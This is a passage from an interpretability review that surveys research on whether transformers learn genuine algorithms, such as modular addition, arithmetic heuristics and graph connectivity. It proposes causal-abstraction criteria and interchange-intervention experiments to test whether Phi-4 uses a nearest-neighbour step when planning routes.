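Other networks solve the same task differently. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained networks on sums that wrap around at 59 and found that some average the two numbers' positions on the circle instead of adding their angles. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint between 8 and 6 lies towards 7, and the midpoint between 0 and 2 lies towards 1, directly opposite. Every other pair that adds up to 2 also has its midpoint on this line through the centre, so the line identifies the answer. The paper calls this method Pizza, because the regions around the lines look like slices, and calls adding the angles Clock.

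Pizza is unreliable for pairs of numbers that are opposite each other on the circle, because their midpoint is always the centre. On a clock, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, although their sums are different. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but pairs that are nearly opposite are still a problem. The networks compensate by using several circles with different spacings. One network got 32.8% of sums right with a single circle and 91.4% with three.

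This weakness also helps to identify the method, because in Pizza, but not in Clock, the score of the right answer depends on how far apart the two numbers are. When Zhong and colleagues isolated one circle in a network with constant attention, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in its output scores and the Clock formula explained 75%. Both methods can solve the task, so measuring accuracy could not have shown which one the network used.

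*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that Clock and Pizza are two versions of a single, more abstract algorithm. Each neuron responds to a group of possible answers, and the network picks the answer where the groups overlap. Similarly, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. So whether the networks use one algorithm or two depends on the level of description, as it does for the steps in nearest neighbour.

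Researchers can also miss an algorithm by looking for the wrong structure. Networks long seemed to use a messier method for modular multiplication than for modular addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reports that the method looked messy because researchers analysed the network with a tool suited to addition. The network turns multiplication into addition of exponents. For example, when numbers wrap around at 7, we can write 2 as 3² and 6 as 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5. If researchers looked inside Phi-4 and found no procedure for comparing distances, they might also have used the wrong tool.

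### Arithmetic by many narrow rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four language models with 6 to 70 billion parameters solve short arithmetic problems such as 226 − 68. They conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than one robust algorithm or stored answers.

Each heuristic is a neuron that responds to a narrow pattern in the numbers. One neuron in Llama3-8B is highly active when the answer to a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range. Other neurons respond when the first number is even, or when the answer leaves a certain remainder after division by a particular number. No single neuron can solve 226 − 68, but several together could. A neuron for answers from 150 to 180 and one for answers that end in 8 would narrow the answer to 158, 168 or 178. A third, for answers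 that leave a remainder of 4 when divided by 7, would pick out 158.

Nikankin and colleagues looked for the parts of the model that matter by setting the rest to its average activity. The parts they kept accounted for 96% of the model's performance, and about 200 neurons per layer were enough in the later layers. A program matched 91% of these neurons to at least one type of pattern.

They then switched off all the neurons for one pattern. On problems that fit the pattern, this lowered accuracy by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. Accuracy fell less on problems that didn't fit. They also used the numbers in each problem to predict which neurons it should depend on. Switching off those neurons reduced accuracy much more than switching off the same number of other heuristic neurons. In Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 of the predicted neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero.

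The models' mistakes fit this explanation too. On the problems that Llama3-8B got wrong, the matching neurons gave slightly less support to the right answer, though there were no fewer of them. The main weakness of the study is that the researchers defined the patterns themselves, so some neurons may do something more systematic than their labels suggest.

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) instead propose that GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B add by rotating helices, as in the Clock algorithm. They found that these models represent a number as a helix, which combines a straight line for the number's size with circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100. When they replaced GPT-J's activity for a number with activity calculated from the helix, the score of the right answer rose by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real activity.

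The two explanations may partly describe the same thing. A neuron for answers that end in 8 responds to every tenth number, so it also crudely detects a position on the circle of 10. The disagreement is about whether the model finds that position by one rule or by many. Kantamneni and Tegmark have good evidence that the model represents the sum as a helix, but many separate neurons could also produce that shape. For dividing by 5 and multiplying by 1.5, the helix captured less of the relevant activity than a standard statistical summary of the same size, so it is probably not a full explanation of arithmetic in these models.

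Narrow rules can also carry over between formats. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, gave three Llama 3 models the same problems as symbols, Python code and word problems. Removing one small set of neurons damaged performance in all three formats. When Llama-3-8B solved an addition or subtraction in another format but not in symbols, copying these neurons' activity from the successful run into the failed one corrected more than 97% of the errors. The copied activity may have contained the answer itself, since it came from the last token in the layers where the answer forms, but the removal experiment doesn't have this problem. So even if the nearest-neighbour primitive worked in every format, it could still consist of many narrow rules.

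### An algorithm and a shortcut in the same network

A network can contain both an algorithm and a rule of thumb, and its training data can determine which one dominates. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026) show this in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*. Their networks receive a table of a graph's direct links and must predict whether a path connects each pair of points.

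The algorithm checks whether two points are connected by following links. Let M be a table with a 1 wherever two points have a direct link, and a 1 for each point paired with itself. The entry for points i and j in Mᵐ then counts the ways to get from i to j in m steps, including steps that stay in place, so a positive entry means a path exists. In the simplified transformer that Ye and colleagues analyse, each layer can multiply three copies of its current table, so the number of links it can follow triples with each layer, reaching 3ᴸ after L layers. They proved that a network with L layers can be right about every graph whose connected points are at most 3ᴸ links apart, but that if none of its weights are negative, it must fail on some graph where the largest such distance is 3ᴸ + 1.

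The shortcut counts links instead of following them. In a random graph, two points that each have many links are usually connected, so guessing "connected" for such pairs works well. The shortcut fails on a graph made of two separate groups of ten points, with every point linked to all the others in its group. Each point has nine links, but no path leads from one group to the other.

Ye and colleagues first trained standard two-layer transformers on random graphs with 20 points. These networks were almost perfect on new random graphs, but almost never got a graph completely right if it consisted of two separate groups or two separate chains. Each chain had ten points, so its ends were nine links apart. Two layers are enough for the algorithm to cover that distance, but the networks had learned something else.

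In the simplified transformer, the algorithm and the shortcut correspond to separate parts of the weights. If the network treats all points alike whatever their labels, each layer's weights have the form

W = P ⊗ I + Q ⊗ J

Here I is the identity matrix, J is a matrix of ones, and ⊗ multiplies each entry of the first matrix by the whole of the second. The part with I, which Ye and colleagues call the algorithmic channel, combines information only between points that share neighbours, so it can follow paths. The part with J, which they call the heuristic channel, adds up information from all the points, and this amounts to counting links. The trained networks came close to this form, although the researchers did not impose it during training.

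Both channels grow early in training, because both get the easy pairs right. Graphs with separate parts then weaken the heuristic channel, because it wrongly predicts paths between the parts. The hardest examples, connected graphs with distances beyond 3ᴸ, strengthen the heuristic channel, because it gives the right answer at distances the algorithmic channel can't reach.

The remedy is to leave those examples out. When Ye and colleagues trained a one-layer network only on graphs within its limit of three links, nearly all of its weight went to the algorithmic channel. Standard two-layer transformers also learned to handle the separate chains when their training graphs stayed within nine links. Training examples could also be too easy, as one-layer networks trained on distances of up to two links did not generalise to three. Those trained on distances of up to four did poorly on both lengths.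 Graphs exactly at the limit gave the best results overall. A few graphs beyond the limit did little harm, as long as the algorithmic channel kept more than about 90% of the weight.

These networks answer without writing out any steps, so the proofs don't apply directly to Phi-4. But the proofs do suggest that different training texts could teach it different methods. If a text gives a good tour without any working, finding that tour may take more computation than the network can do in one run, so training on the text may encourage guessing from surface features. The network is more likely to be able to produce a worked nearest-neighbour solution, because it only has to make one comparison of distances at a time.

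### How varied the training problems are

The number of different problems in the training data can matter too. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on sequences from Markov chains, which are random processes where the next state depends only on the current one. Each chain had ten states and its own table of probabilities for moving between them. The networks had to predict the next state of a sequence, and they used four strategies:

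| Strategy | What the network measures in the sequence | How it predicts the next state |
|---|---|---|
| Simple generalising | How often each state occurs | From those frequencies |
| Full generalising | How often each state follows another | From what usually follows the current state |
| Simple memorising | How often each state occurs | It identifies a training chain and recalls its table |
| Full memorising | How often each state follows another | It identifies a training chain and recalls its table |

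Networks trained on few chains ended up memorising. Above a first threshold in the number of chains, they learned to generalise fully but switched to memorising with enough further training. Above a second threshold, they appeared to keep generalising indefinitely. Gibson and colleagues suggest this is because the networks could no longer reliably store and retrieve all the tables.

The researchers also traced the connections behind each strategy by replacing the signal along one connection at a time with its average. In the full generalising strategy, the first attention layer attends to the previous state, and the second attends to the states that followed earlier occurrences of the current state. In the full memorising strategy, the network builds a summary of the whole sequence that identifies the chain, and later layers use it to retrieve that chain's probabilities.

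A memorising network can still predict unseen sequences from chains it was trained on, and fails only on sequences from new chains.

### Working out a rule from its consequences

Some networks can learn part of a rule that their training never shows them directly. Gray (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, used cellular automata, which are rows of cells that each contain 0 or 1 and change together according to a fixed rule. Under one of these rules, a cell becomes 1 if it and its two neighbours contain an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise. Gray chose one of the eight possible three-cell patterns, for example 100, and gave the network no feedback on its predictions wherever that pattern occurred.

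The missing pattern produces a different output from the patterns most similar to it. The pattern 100 produces a 1, but changing any one of its cells gives 000, 110 or 101, which all produce a 0. Gray proved that several methods that predict from similar examples must therefore get the missing pattern wrong.

A two-layer transformer had to predict four steps in a row, with each prediction feeding into the next. A wrong value for the missing pattern caused mistakes in later steps, at cells where the network did get feedback. After short training, 8 of 80 runs recovered the missing value. With longer training on patterns that had failed at first, 47 of 60 runs did. On a more complex rule with 8 of 32 patterns missing, all ten runs succeeded, but none did when the network predicted only one step.

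This is good evidence that transformers can do more than imitate similar examples. It is weaker evidence that the network learned a compact rule, because the network could have stored a table of eight patterns and filled in the last entry from its consequences. Gray fitted a polynomial to the outputs of two successful networks and recovered the odd-number rule, but a polynomial with eight coefficients can fit any table of eight outputs. Gray claims only that the networks compute the right function, not that they use a particular circuit.

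A lookup table is a less likely explanation for the results of Gray's second experiment. After training on 48 of the 49 possible pairs of operations, a network had to infer which two operations connected a set of numbers. When Gray changed some of the numbers to fit a different operation, the network named the new operation 77% to 100% of the time.

### The same computation in separately trained models

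An internal computation is less likely to be an accident of one training run if every run leads to it. *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores* (Schiffman, 2026) introduces a method to look for such shared computations. The method finds a small set of directions along which a model's activity varies a lot and strongly affects the output. Schiffman calls this set an algorithmic core if the model still works when only these directions are kept and falls to about chance when they are removed.

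Three small transformers trained separately on the same four-state Markov chain had very different weights. Each had a three-dimensional core within its 64 dimensions, and the cores pointed in nearly unrelated directions. After a change of coordinates, however, the cores carried almost the same information, with correlations near 0.99, a similarity that comparing directions alone would have missed. Each core's changes from one token to the next also closely matched the true chain.

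In modular addition, the method recovered rotations without Schiffman specifying in advance what to look for. That would be useful for a task such as nearest neighbour, where nobody knows what form the computation takes. The cores appeared when the networks began to generalise, although different networks used different rotations.

Schiffman also found a one-dimensional core in each of six language models, the largest with 32 billion parameters. The core controls whether a verb is singular or plural, and flipping it makes the models write "is" instead of "are". This is strong evidence that the models share an internal variable, but it doesn't show that they run a procedure with several steps. For a task with more steps, working out who receives something in a sentence, the same models had two cores at different points, linked by a simple linear operation.

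### Looking for a search algorithm in Llama

In the work that led to AlgoTrace, Eberle and colleagues tested whether Llama-3.1-8B uses a known search algorithm. They described rooms connected in a small tree and asked the model whether a path led from the lobby to a goal room. They checked for breadth-first search, which works outwards from the start, and depth-first search, which follows one branch to its end before trying another.

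They assumed that each layer might carry out one step of the search. At every layer, they took the two rooms with the most similar internal representations as the current step, then compared the resulting sequence with every order in which either algorithm could explore the tree. On average, only 18% of the steps matched breadth-first search and 24% matched depth-first search. A 70-billion-parameter version of the model didn't match either algorithm closely.

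Attention showed a more gradual pattern. The last token attended significantly more to rooms on the correct path in 14 of the 32 layers, and significantly more to rooms on the wrong path in only three. *How do LLMs Solve Multi-step Reasoning?*, a short account of the same study, concludes that the model relies on "policy-dependent shifts" rather than a step-by-step search.

The poor match is only weak evidence against a search, because a transformer can explore many paths at once. The connectivity networks extend every path in parallel and triple their reach at each layer, so they would probably fail this test even when they follow links correctly. Eberle and colleagues also observed the model's activity without changing it, so their results don't show whether the attention pattern affects the answer. The results make it unlikely that Llama visits one pair of rooms per layer in a textbook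 order, but they don't show what it does instead.

### What the nearest-neighbour evidence lacks

For modular addition, researchers can write down what the network should compute at each stage and check this against its neurons. Lippl and colleagues found a vector that makes nearest-neighbour tours more common, but they haven't identified where Phi-4 represents the distances, how it compares them or how it excludes visited cities. Even the evidence for a bag of heuristics is more detailed than theirs, since Nikankin and colleagues could use the numbers in a problem to predict which neurons the model would depend on to solve it.

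The stronger studies also compare specific alternatives. Clock and Pizza predict different output scores, and when there are two separate groups, following links gives different answers from counting them. For nearest neighbour, it would be useful to compare a single procedure for finding the smallest distance with a collection of neurons that each respond to one range of distances, such as the twenties. The collection would probably find the nearest city when it is much closer than the others, but make more mistakes when choosing between distances of 26 and 29. A general procedure should handle both cases, unless its representation of the numbers is imprecise.

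Most of the clear cases of a transformer running an algorithm involve small networks that learned a single task from data the researchers controlled. Nanda and colleagues trained theirs for thousands of passes over the data, with a penalty on large weights that pushed it towards a compact solution. They write that the analysis took a lot of manual work. Phi-4 learned a huge range of tasks, and its training may never have put the same pressure on it to find one compact way of comparing distances. The small networks show that transformers can learn algorithms, but not how often large language models do. The evidence on arithmetic in large models is mixed.

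But a single nearest-neighbour step is not much bigger than the tasks in these studies. From the first city of a six-city map, Phi-4 has to compare only five distances to choose the next city. Researchers could analyse that choice with the same methods, including formal tests of a proposed internal algorithm, before trying to explain a response thousands of tokens long.

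## Which criteria would establish a genuine algorithmic abstraction?

If Phi-4 has an algorithmic abstraction for the nearest-neighbour step, its internal activity should represent the current city, the visited cities and the remaining distances, and the model should use these variables to choose the next city.

The table below turns this into seven criteria. Each row includes a result that would count as a failure, because researchers could otherwise interpret almost any outcome as support. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes similar calls for reproducible, falsifiable claims.

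| Criterion | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Correct steps | The model almost always picks the nearest unvisited city when it is looking for it | It often picks another city, or succeeds only when one city is much closer than the rest |
| Invariance to labels and format | Accuracy stays the same when researchers rename the cities or put the distances in a table | Accuracy falls although the distances are the same |
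| Relevant variables represented | A simple decoder recovers the current city, the visited cities and the distances from the model's activity on new maps | The decoder fails, or does just as well on an untrained copy of the model |
| Variables causally used | Replacing one variable changes the next city as the algorithm predicts | The next city stays the same, or changes in some other way |
| Necessity under removal | Removing a variable makes the model pick wrong cities but leaves unrelated abilities intact | The model still picks the right city, or stops working altogether |
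| Reuse across tasks | The same internal variables control a similar choice elsewhere, such as finding the cheapest flight | Each task depends on separate activity |
| Prediction of errors | The proposed procedure predicts on which maps the model goes wrong, and which city it picks instead | The errors depend on something irrelevant to the procedure, such as unusual city names |

A large set of memorised comparisons could satisfy the first two criteria, and a network can contain variables that it never uses. Showing that the network uses its variables requires an experiment that changes them one at a time.

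### Swapping one variable between two runs

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, define what it means for an algorithm to describe a network faithfully. It isn't enough for both to give the same answers. Changes inside the network must also have the same effects as the corresponding changes to the algorithm's variables. For every such change i, this means

τ(network after i) = algorithm after ω(i)

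Here τ translates the network's activity into values of the algorithm's variables, and ω translates a change to the network into a change to the algorithm. If the equation holds, we get the same result whether we change the network and then translate, or translate first and then change the algorithm.

The translation can leave out a lot of detail. Geiger and colleagues show that it consists of ignoring some neurons, grouping others into a single variable, and treating many patterns of activity as the same value. In the nearest-neighbour algorithm, thousands of slightly different patterns might all mean that the current city is city 4.

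The main test of such a translation is an interchange intervention. Researchers run the network on two inputs, copy the activity that supposedly holds one variable from the second run into the first, and let the first run continue. They then make the same swap in the algorithm and compare the answers.

For example, suppose Phi-4's route on the six-city map that Lippl and colleagues print starts with cities 0, 5, 4 and 1, in that order. Cities 2 and 3 are left. City 3 is 27 away from city 1 and city 2 is 36 away, so the next city should be 3.

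In another run, Phi-4 has visited the same cities in the order 0, 5, 1, 4. City 2 is 38 away from city 4 and city 3, the only other city left, is 46 away, so the next city should be 2. The route already departed from the heuristic by going from city 5 to city 1 when city 4 was closer, but the rule still determines the next step.

The two runs have the same distances and visited cities and differ only in the current city. If we copy only that variable from the second run into the first, Phi-4's answer should change from 3 to 2.

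One successful swap would still be weak evidence, because the second run's own answer is also 2. We might have copied that answer instead of the current city, especially if we took the activity from a late layer. Swaps from other runs can separate these possibilities. In each row of the next table, we edit the run that has visited 0, 5, 4 and 1, whose unedited answer is 3.

| Route in the other run | Variable we copy | Answer if the swap works | Answer if we copied the other run's answer |
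|---|---|---|---|
| 0-5-1-4 | Current city: 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 0-4 | Current city: 4 | 2 | 5 |
| 0-5-1-3 | Visited cities: 0, 1, 3 and 5 | 4 | 2 |
| 0-4-1-5 | Current city: 5 | 3 | 3 |

The second and third swaps are the most informative. In the third, Phi-4 is still at city 1 but now has cities 2 and 4 left, which are 36 and 28 away. So it should go to city 4, which neither run would choose without the swap.

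Geiger and colleagues measure success by interchange intervention accuracy, which is the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same answer. If Phi-4 answered 2, 2, 4 and 3 in the four rows, it would score 100%. If the swaps had no effect, it would score 25%, because the algorithm predicts no change in the last row. If we had copied the other run's answer each time, it would score 50%. The score depends on which swaps researchers include, so they should report separately the swaps for which the algorithm predicts a new answer.

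Geiger and colleagues use the example of a network that receives two pairs of shapes and should answer "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The natural algorithm checks each pair and then compares the two results. For the input triangle, triangle, triangle, square, only the first pair matches, so the answer is "false". For square, triangle, triangle, triangle, only the second pair matches, so the answer is also "false". If we copy the result for the first pair from the second run into the first run, neither pair matches and the answer should become "true".

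Geiger and colleagues set the weights of one such network by hand and confirmed that every swap had the predicted effect. When they trained a network on the task instead, they could not tell from its weights whether it used the same algorithm. They found the variables with distributed alignment search, a method that learns how to rotate a layer's activity so that a few of the new coordinates hold one variable. Researchers can then swap only those coordinates. They would need a similar method for Phi-4, because the current city is unlikely to have dedicated neurons.

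### What adding the nearest-neighbour vector leaves untested

Injecting the nearest-neighbour vector doesn't test any of these variables, because the vector is the same for every map and every step. If Phi-4 is already selecting the nearest city, adding the vector should leave the answer at 3 in the first run and 2 in the second, whether Phi-4 compares distances or recalls memorised pairs of numbers.

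The vector might instead correspond to a variable for the current strategy, with values such as "nearest neighbour", "check every tour" and "guess". Researchers could test this with an interchange intervention too, by copying the proposed variable from a nearest-neighbour run into a run that checks every tour. If Phi-4 then began to choose the nearest city, that would be good evidence that the model represents its strategy, but it wouldn't show how the model carries out the strategy.

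An interchange intervention copies values that the model produced on another input, whereas researchers choose the strength of an injection and can push the activity further along the vector than it would normally go.

### A network that contains values it doesn't use

Even when a textbook algorithm seems obvious, a network may not pass along the values that the algorithm would calculate. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained three ten-layer transformers to find a single digit of a number N written in base B. The prompt specifies the digit's position D, counting from zero on the right. The formula is

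digit = ⌊N / Bᴰ⌋ mod B

where the brackets mean rounding down and "mod B" means the remainder after dividing by B. For instance, the tens digit of 345 has B = 10 and D = 1. Dividing 345 by 10 gives 34.5, which rounds down to 34, and the remainder after dividing by 10 is 4.

The networks were right 99.83% of the time on combinations of numbers and bases absent from their training data. Darade and Thorat then trained linear decoders to recover the formula's intermediate values from the networks' activity. At the token that gives the position D, the decoders explained all of the variation in Bᴰ and 96% of the variation in N / Bᴰ. Linear decoders given N, B and D directly explained only 25% and 50%, respectively. The networks appeared to be working through the formula step by step.

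To test this, Darade and Thorat ran a second prompt, called the donor, and replaced the information the output tokens receive from the position token in the original run with the information they receive from it in the donor run. Suppose the original prompt asks for the tens digit of 345 and the donor asks for the tens digit of 385. If the output depended on the value of N / Bᴰ at the position token, the answer should change from 4 to 8.

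When the donor differed only in N, or only in B, the networks gave the original answer every time. When the donor differed only in D, they gave the donor's answer 99.84% of the time. The output tokens were therefore using the position token to identify the requested digit, and the richer values at that token had no effect through this route.

Darade and Thorat also searched for the attention connections the networks need. They kept about 20% of the candidate connections, and the networks still answered 93.4% of the prompts correctly. In the remaining connections, information about N, B and D mostly reached the output tokens separately.

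Darade and Thorat's result rules out the explanation that the output depends on intermediate values computed at the position token. They don't claim that the networks never compute the formula, since the output tokens may combine the three numbers by some kind of arithmetic that the researchers haven't yet worked out.

A similar mistake would be easy to make with Phi-4, because a decoder might recover the smallest distance from the activity at the current city's token even if Phi-4 chose the next city from other information. A decoder's success doesn't even show that a network has learned to calculate the decoded value, since some of the formula's values were easy to decode from Darade and Thorat's networks before any training. The criterion for represented variables therefore includes a comparison with an untrained model.

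### Removing a variable

Removal tests whether the model needs a variable for its normal behaviour. Lippl and colleagues subtracted vectors instead, but subtracting a vector isn't the same as removing what it represents. Subtraction moves the activity h by a fixed amount along the vector v, while removal sets the activity along v to zero:

Subtraction: h′ = h − αv

Removal: h′ = h − (⟨v, h⟩ / ‖v‖²)v

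If v has length 1 and the activity along it is 3, subtracting 5v leaves −2. The model might never produce this value on its own, so any change in behaviour could come from the unusual activity. Removing the activity along v leaves 0, which may also be unusual, so some researchers replace the activity with its average instead.

Removing a variable that a network uses may do no harm if the network has a second copy. The route solver LEHD had such a backup, since removing only one of its two key dimensions did little damage. Researchers should therefore look for copies before they conclude that Phi-4 doesn't need a variable.

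Geiger and colleagues point out a more basic limit of removal, which can show whether a network uses a concept but not how. If removing the current city made Phi-4 pick cities at random, we would know that it needs this variable, but not whether it compares distances or looks up memorised pairs, since both methods require the current city. Swapping in a different current city would not settle this alone either, because a model that had memorised the comparisons would also respond correctly. Researchers would also need to change the distances to numbers that memorised comparisons are unlikely to cover.

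### Can any network match any algorithm?

Interchange interventions work only if researchers know which activity holds each variable. In a large network, they have to search for a mapping from variables to activity that makes the swaps succeed, and a flexible enough search may find one in any network.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under a few assumptions, any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves the task if the translation between them can be any reversible function. The main assumptions are that every layer keeps different inputs distinct and that some pattern of activity in each layer can produce each possible output.

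This can happen when the translation itself runs the algorithm. If a layer's activity still identifies the whole input, the translation can decode that input, calculate the algorithm's variables and then choose activity that leads to the required answer. Every swap then succeeds, even though the network could be doing something quite different.

Sutter and colleagues also tested language models with 31 to 410 million parameters on sentences about two people. If Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it away, the model should predict that Juana receives it. The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records the order of the names. With a flexible translation, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100% even in untrained models, which can't do the task.

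One reply is to allow only simple translations, such as the rotations in distributed alignment search. In the largest model, rotations gave nearly perfect accuracy only after full training, and their success roughly followed the model's ability to do the task. But failing to find a rotation that works is less informative than finding one, because a real algorithm may be encoded in a way that no rotation can isolate. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that networks encode some information this way, and Geiger and colleagues avoid assuming linearity in their theory for the same reason.

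Another reply is that the theorem guarantees only that a suitable translation exists, not that researchers can learn one from limited data or that it will work on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues accept this, but they measured accuracy on examples kept out of the search, so testing on more examples of the same kind isn't enough. For nearest neighbour, researchers could fit the translation on maps with numbered cities and test it on maps with named towns. They should also repeat the search on an untrained copy of Phi-4. If the copy scored just as well, the score would not be evidence of what Phi-4 had learned.

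### When several algorithms fit

Even without such flexible translations, more than one algorithm can pass the test. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network has only two hidden layers of three neurons, so they could check every part of it.

Two algorithms for XOR, each with different intermediate steps, both matched the same network perfectly, and there were 159 ways to map one or the other onto its neurons. The network also contained 85 parts that could each compute XOR alone, and these had an average of about 536 possible interpretations each. In further experiments, fewer than 2% of the trained networks had only one match between an algorithm and their neurons.

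These results may exaggerate the problem for language models. XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from small added random noise, so there are few inputs on which two algorithms could differ. The number of explanations also fell as Méloux and colleagues trained the same network on more functions at once, up to four. But it rose steeply with the size of the network, and Phi-4 is vastly larger. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show that it does.

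Several explanations can be acceptable for our question if they agree on whether the model uses a general procedure. Phi-4 might go through the distances one by one and keep the smallest, or it might compare them all at once. Both are general procedures for finding the nearest city, so we could conclude that Phi-4 has an abstraction without knowing which one it uses. It would be a serious problem if a general comparison and a collection of narrow rules fitted equally well, so researchers should concentrate on swaps for which these two explanations predict different cities.

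Swaps can also mislead by making the network work in an unusual way. Méloux and colleagues describe a debate about this. Makelov and colleagues argue that an intervention can activate "dormant pathways", connections that play no part in the network's normal behaviour. Wu and colleagues reply, among other things, that the resulting explanation is still useful if it lets us predict and control the network.

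That reply is reasonable if the goal is to control Phi-4, but it doesn't help establish how Phi-4 normally chooses a city. Removing the activity would help, because the choice should stay the same if the activity normally plays no part in it. A variable that passes both tests is more likely to be part of the procedure Phi-4 uses.

### Does an abstraction have to work everywhere?

A model can have a genuine algorithm and still fail on some inputs. No model or person could find the nearest city on every possible map. A delivery driver who can pick the nearest of six addresses will make mistakes with 600, especially if several are about equally far away, but we would still say that she knows how to find the nearest address. The network that Nanda and colleagues analysed can only add numbers up to 112, yet its method is clearly an algorithm.

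A more reasonable standard depends on why the model fails outside its range. The driver fails on the long list because she loses her place or runs out of time, and she could do better with a pencil. If she could compare 26 with 29 but not 126 with 129, because she had only seen two-digit distances, her ability would look much more like a memorised pattern. The same number of mistakes can therefore support different conclusions, which is the main reason to include error prediction among the criteria.

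People also use heuristics that are general but inexact. Someone in a hurry might compare only the first two digits of each distance and treat 261 and 268 as equal. This rule works with any city names and any layout, so it could be a genuine abstraction, though it isn't quite "go to the nearest city". If Phi-4 used it, researchers should describe the primitive more accurately instead of concluding that the model had none.

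Geiger and colleagues likewise argue that faithfulness should be a matter of degree. In their framework, researchers choose a measure of agreement, a range of inputs and a cut-off. They suggest that some inputs might need a perfectly faithful explanation for safety reasons, while others matter less. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes research on large models as aiming for approximate agreement between network and algorithm, because exact agreement is rarely realistic.

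Even with a cut-off, the general procedure must be compared with other explanations. A collection of narrow rules might agree with nearest neighbour on 95% of swaps because most comparisons are easy. The general procedure should do better than that collection on the difficult cases. Researchers should also state the range a result covers, for example that Phi-4 finds the nearest of up to twelve cities, in any format, when the distances have two or three digits.

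### How the nearest-neighbour primitive scores

Most of the evidence these criteria require for a nearest-neighbour abstraction is missing. The scores below cover only the nearest-neighbour step and exclude results about other primitives.

| Criterion | Score | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Correct steps | Partly met | Phi-4 writes some complete nearest-neighbour tours, but its accuracy on single steps is unknown |
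| Invariance to labels and format | Untested | Nearest-neighbour clusters appear on larger maps, but these maps also use numbered cities |
| Relevant variables represented | Untested | Clusters separate kinds of step, but don't show which city is current or which ones the model has visited |
| Variables causally used | Untested | Injection changes how often Phi-4 writes nearest-neighbour tours, without changing any one variable |
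| Necessity under removal | Untested | Subtracting the distance vector affects adding up distances, which is a different primitive |
| Reuse across tasks | Untested | Vectors from other tasks affect tours, but there are no results for the nearest-neighbour vector in another task |
| Prediction of errors | Partly met | Accuracy is lower when the nearest-neighbour tour is far from the shortest, but no one has predicted which steps go wrong |

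The score for represented variables could reasonably be higher. GPT-4o labelled clusters in Lippl and colleagues' data with phrases such as "Next node in path sequence" and "Return to starting point in route", so Phi-4's activity does reflect a city's role in a route. But a cluster for the next city contains every city that has that role, so it doesn't identify the particular city, which the algorithm requires.

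Lippl and colleagues found a link between accuracy and how close the nearest-neighbour tour is to the shortest tour. The score for prediction of errors depends on this link, which is evidence about the whole heuristic. We would expect the same link whether the model found each city by a general comparison or by narrow rules, so the evidence only partly meets the criterion.

Phi-4 might still meet the untested criteria. The injection results make it worth looking for the variables, and they already support the existence of an internal signal that selects the heuristic, though this isn't one of the seven criteria.

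### An experiment to fill the gaps

One experiment on the choice of the next city could test all seven criteria. Researchers would give Phi-4 a map and a partial route, tell it to go to the nearest unvisited city, and write the start of its answer for it: "The nearest unvisited city is". Phi-4 would only have to complete the sentence. This avoids long responses, in which one mistake affects everything that follows.

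The maps should leave at least five cities unvisited, so that a random guess is right no more than 20% of the time. Researchers would vary the city names, the layout of the distances, the number of digits and the gap between the two smallest distances. Phi-4's accuracy on these prompts would test correct steps and invariance. If the model were accurate only within a certain range of these variations, the rest of the experiment should stay within it, because there is little point in looking for a procedure where the model fails.

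Next, they would look for the current city with distributed alignment search. At a chosen layer and token, the method learns a rotation R and swaps the first k coordinates:

h′ = Rᵀ[first k coordinates of Rh₂, remaining coordinates of Rh₁]

Here h₁ is the activity in the run that researchers edit, h₂ is the activity in the other run, and Rᵀ reverses the rotation. The method adjusts R until Phi-4's answers match the algorithm's as often as possible. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) credits Wu and colleagues with showing that this search works on large language models, so Phi-4's size shouldn't prevent it.

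Researchers would fit R on numbered cities and sentences, then test it on named towns and tables without refitting it. They should include many swaps like the one from the route 0-4, where copying the other run's answer would give the wrong city. They would also check that a simple decoder recovers the current city from the k coordinates. The search should score much lower on an untrained copy of Phi-4, and on a wrong algorithm such as "go to the lowest-numbered unvisited city".

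The visited cities may be harder to find. Phi-4 might never store them as a list, because its attention heads can attend to the earlier route at any step. It could instead have a separate signal for each city that makes the model less likely to choose that city again. Researchers should test both possibilities, since failing to find a list would otherwise look like evidence against the algorithm.

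Researchers also need to swap the distances separately. Starting from city 1, with cities 2 and 3 left, replacing the 27 with 40 should change the answer from 3 to 2, while replacing it with 30 should not. They could then use three-digit distances to test whether the model follows a single general procedure or a collection of rules for particular ranges of numbers.

To test necessity, researchers would replace the k coordinates with their average over many runs. Phi-4 should then often pick the wrong city but still be able to answer questions that don't depend on the current city, such as "How far is city 1 from city 3?" To test reuse, they would keep the same rotation and ask Phi-4 for the cheapest flight from a given airport. If the coordinates for the current city also control the departure airport, the model is probably using the same variable for both tasks.

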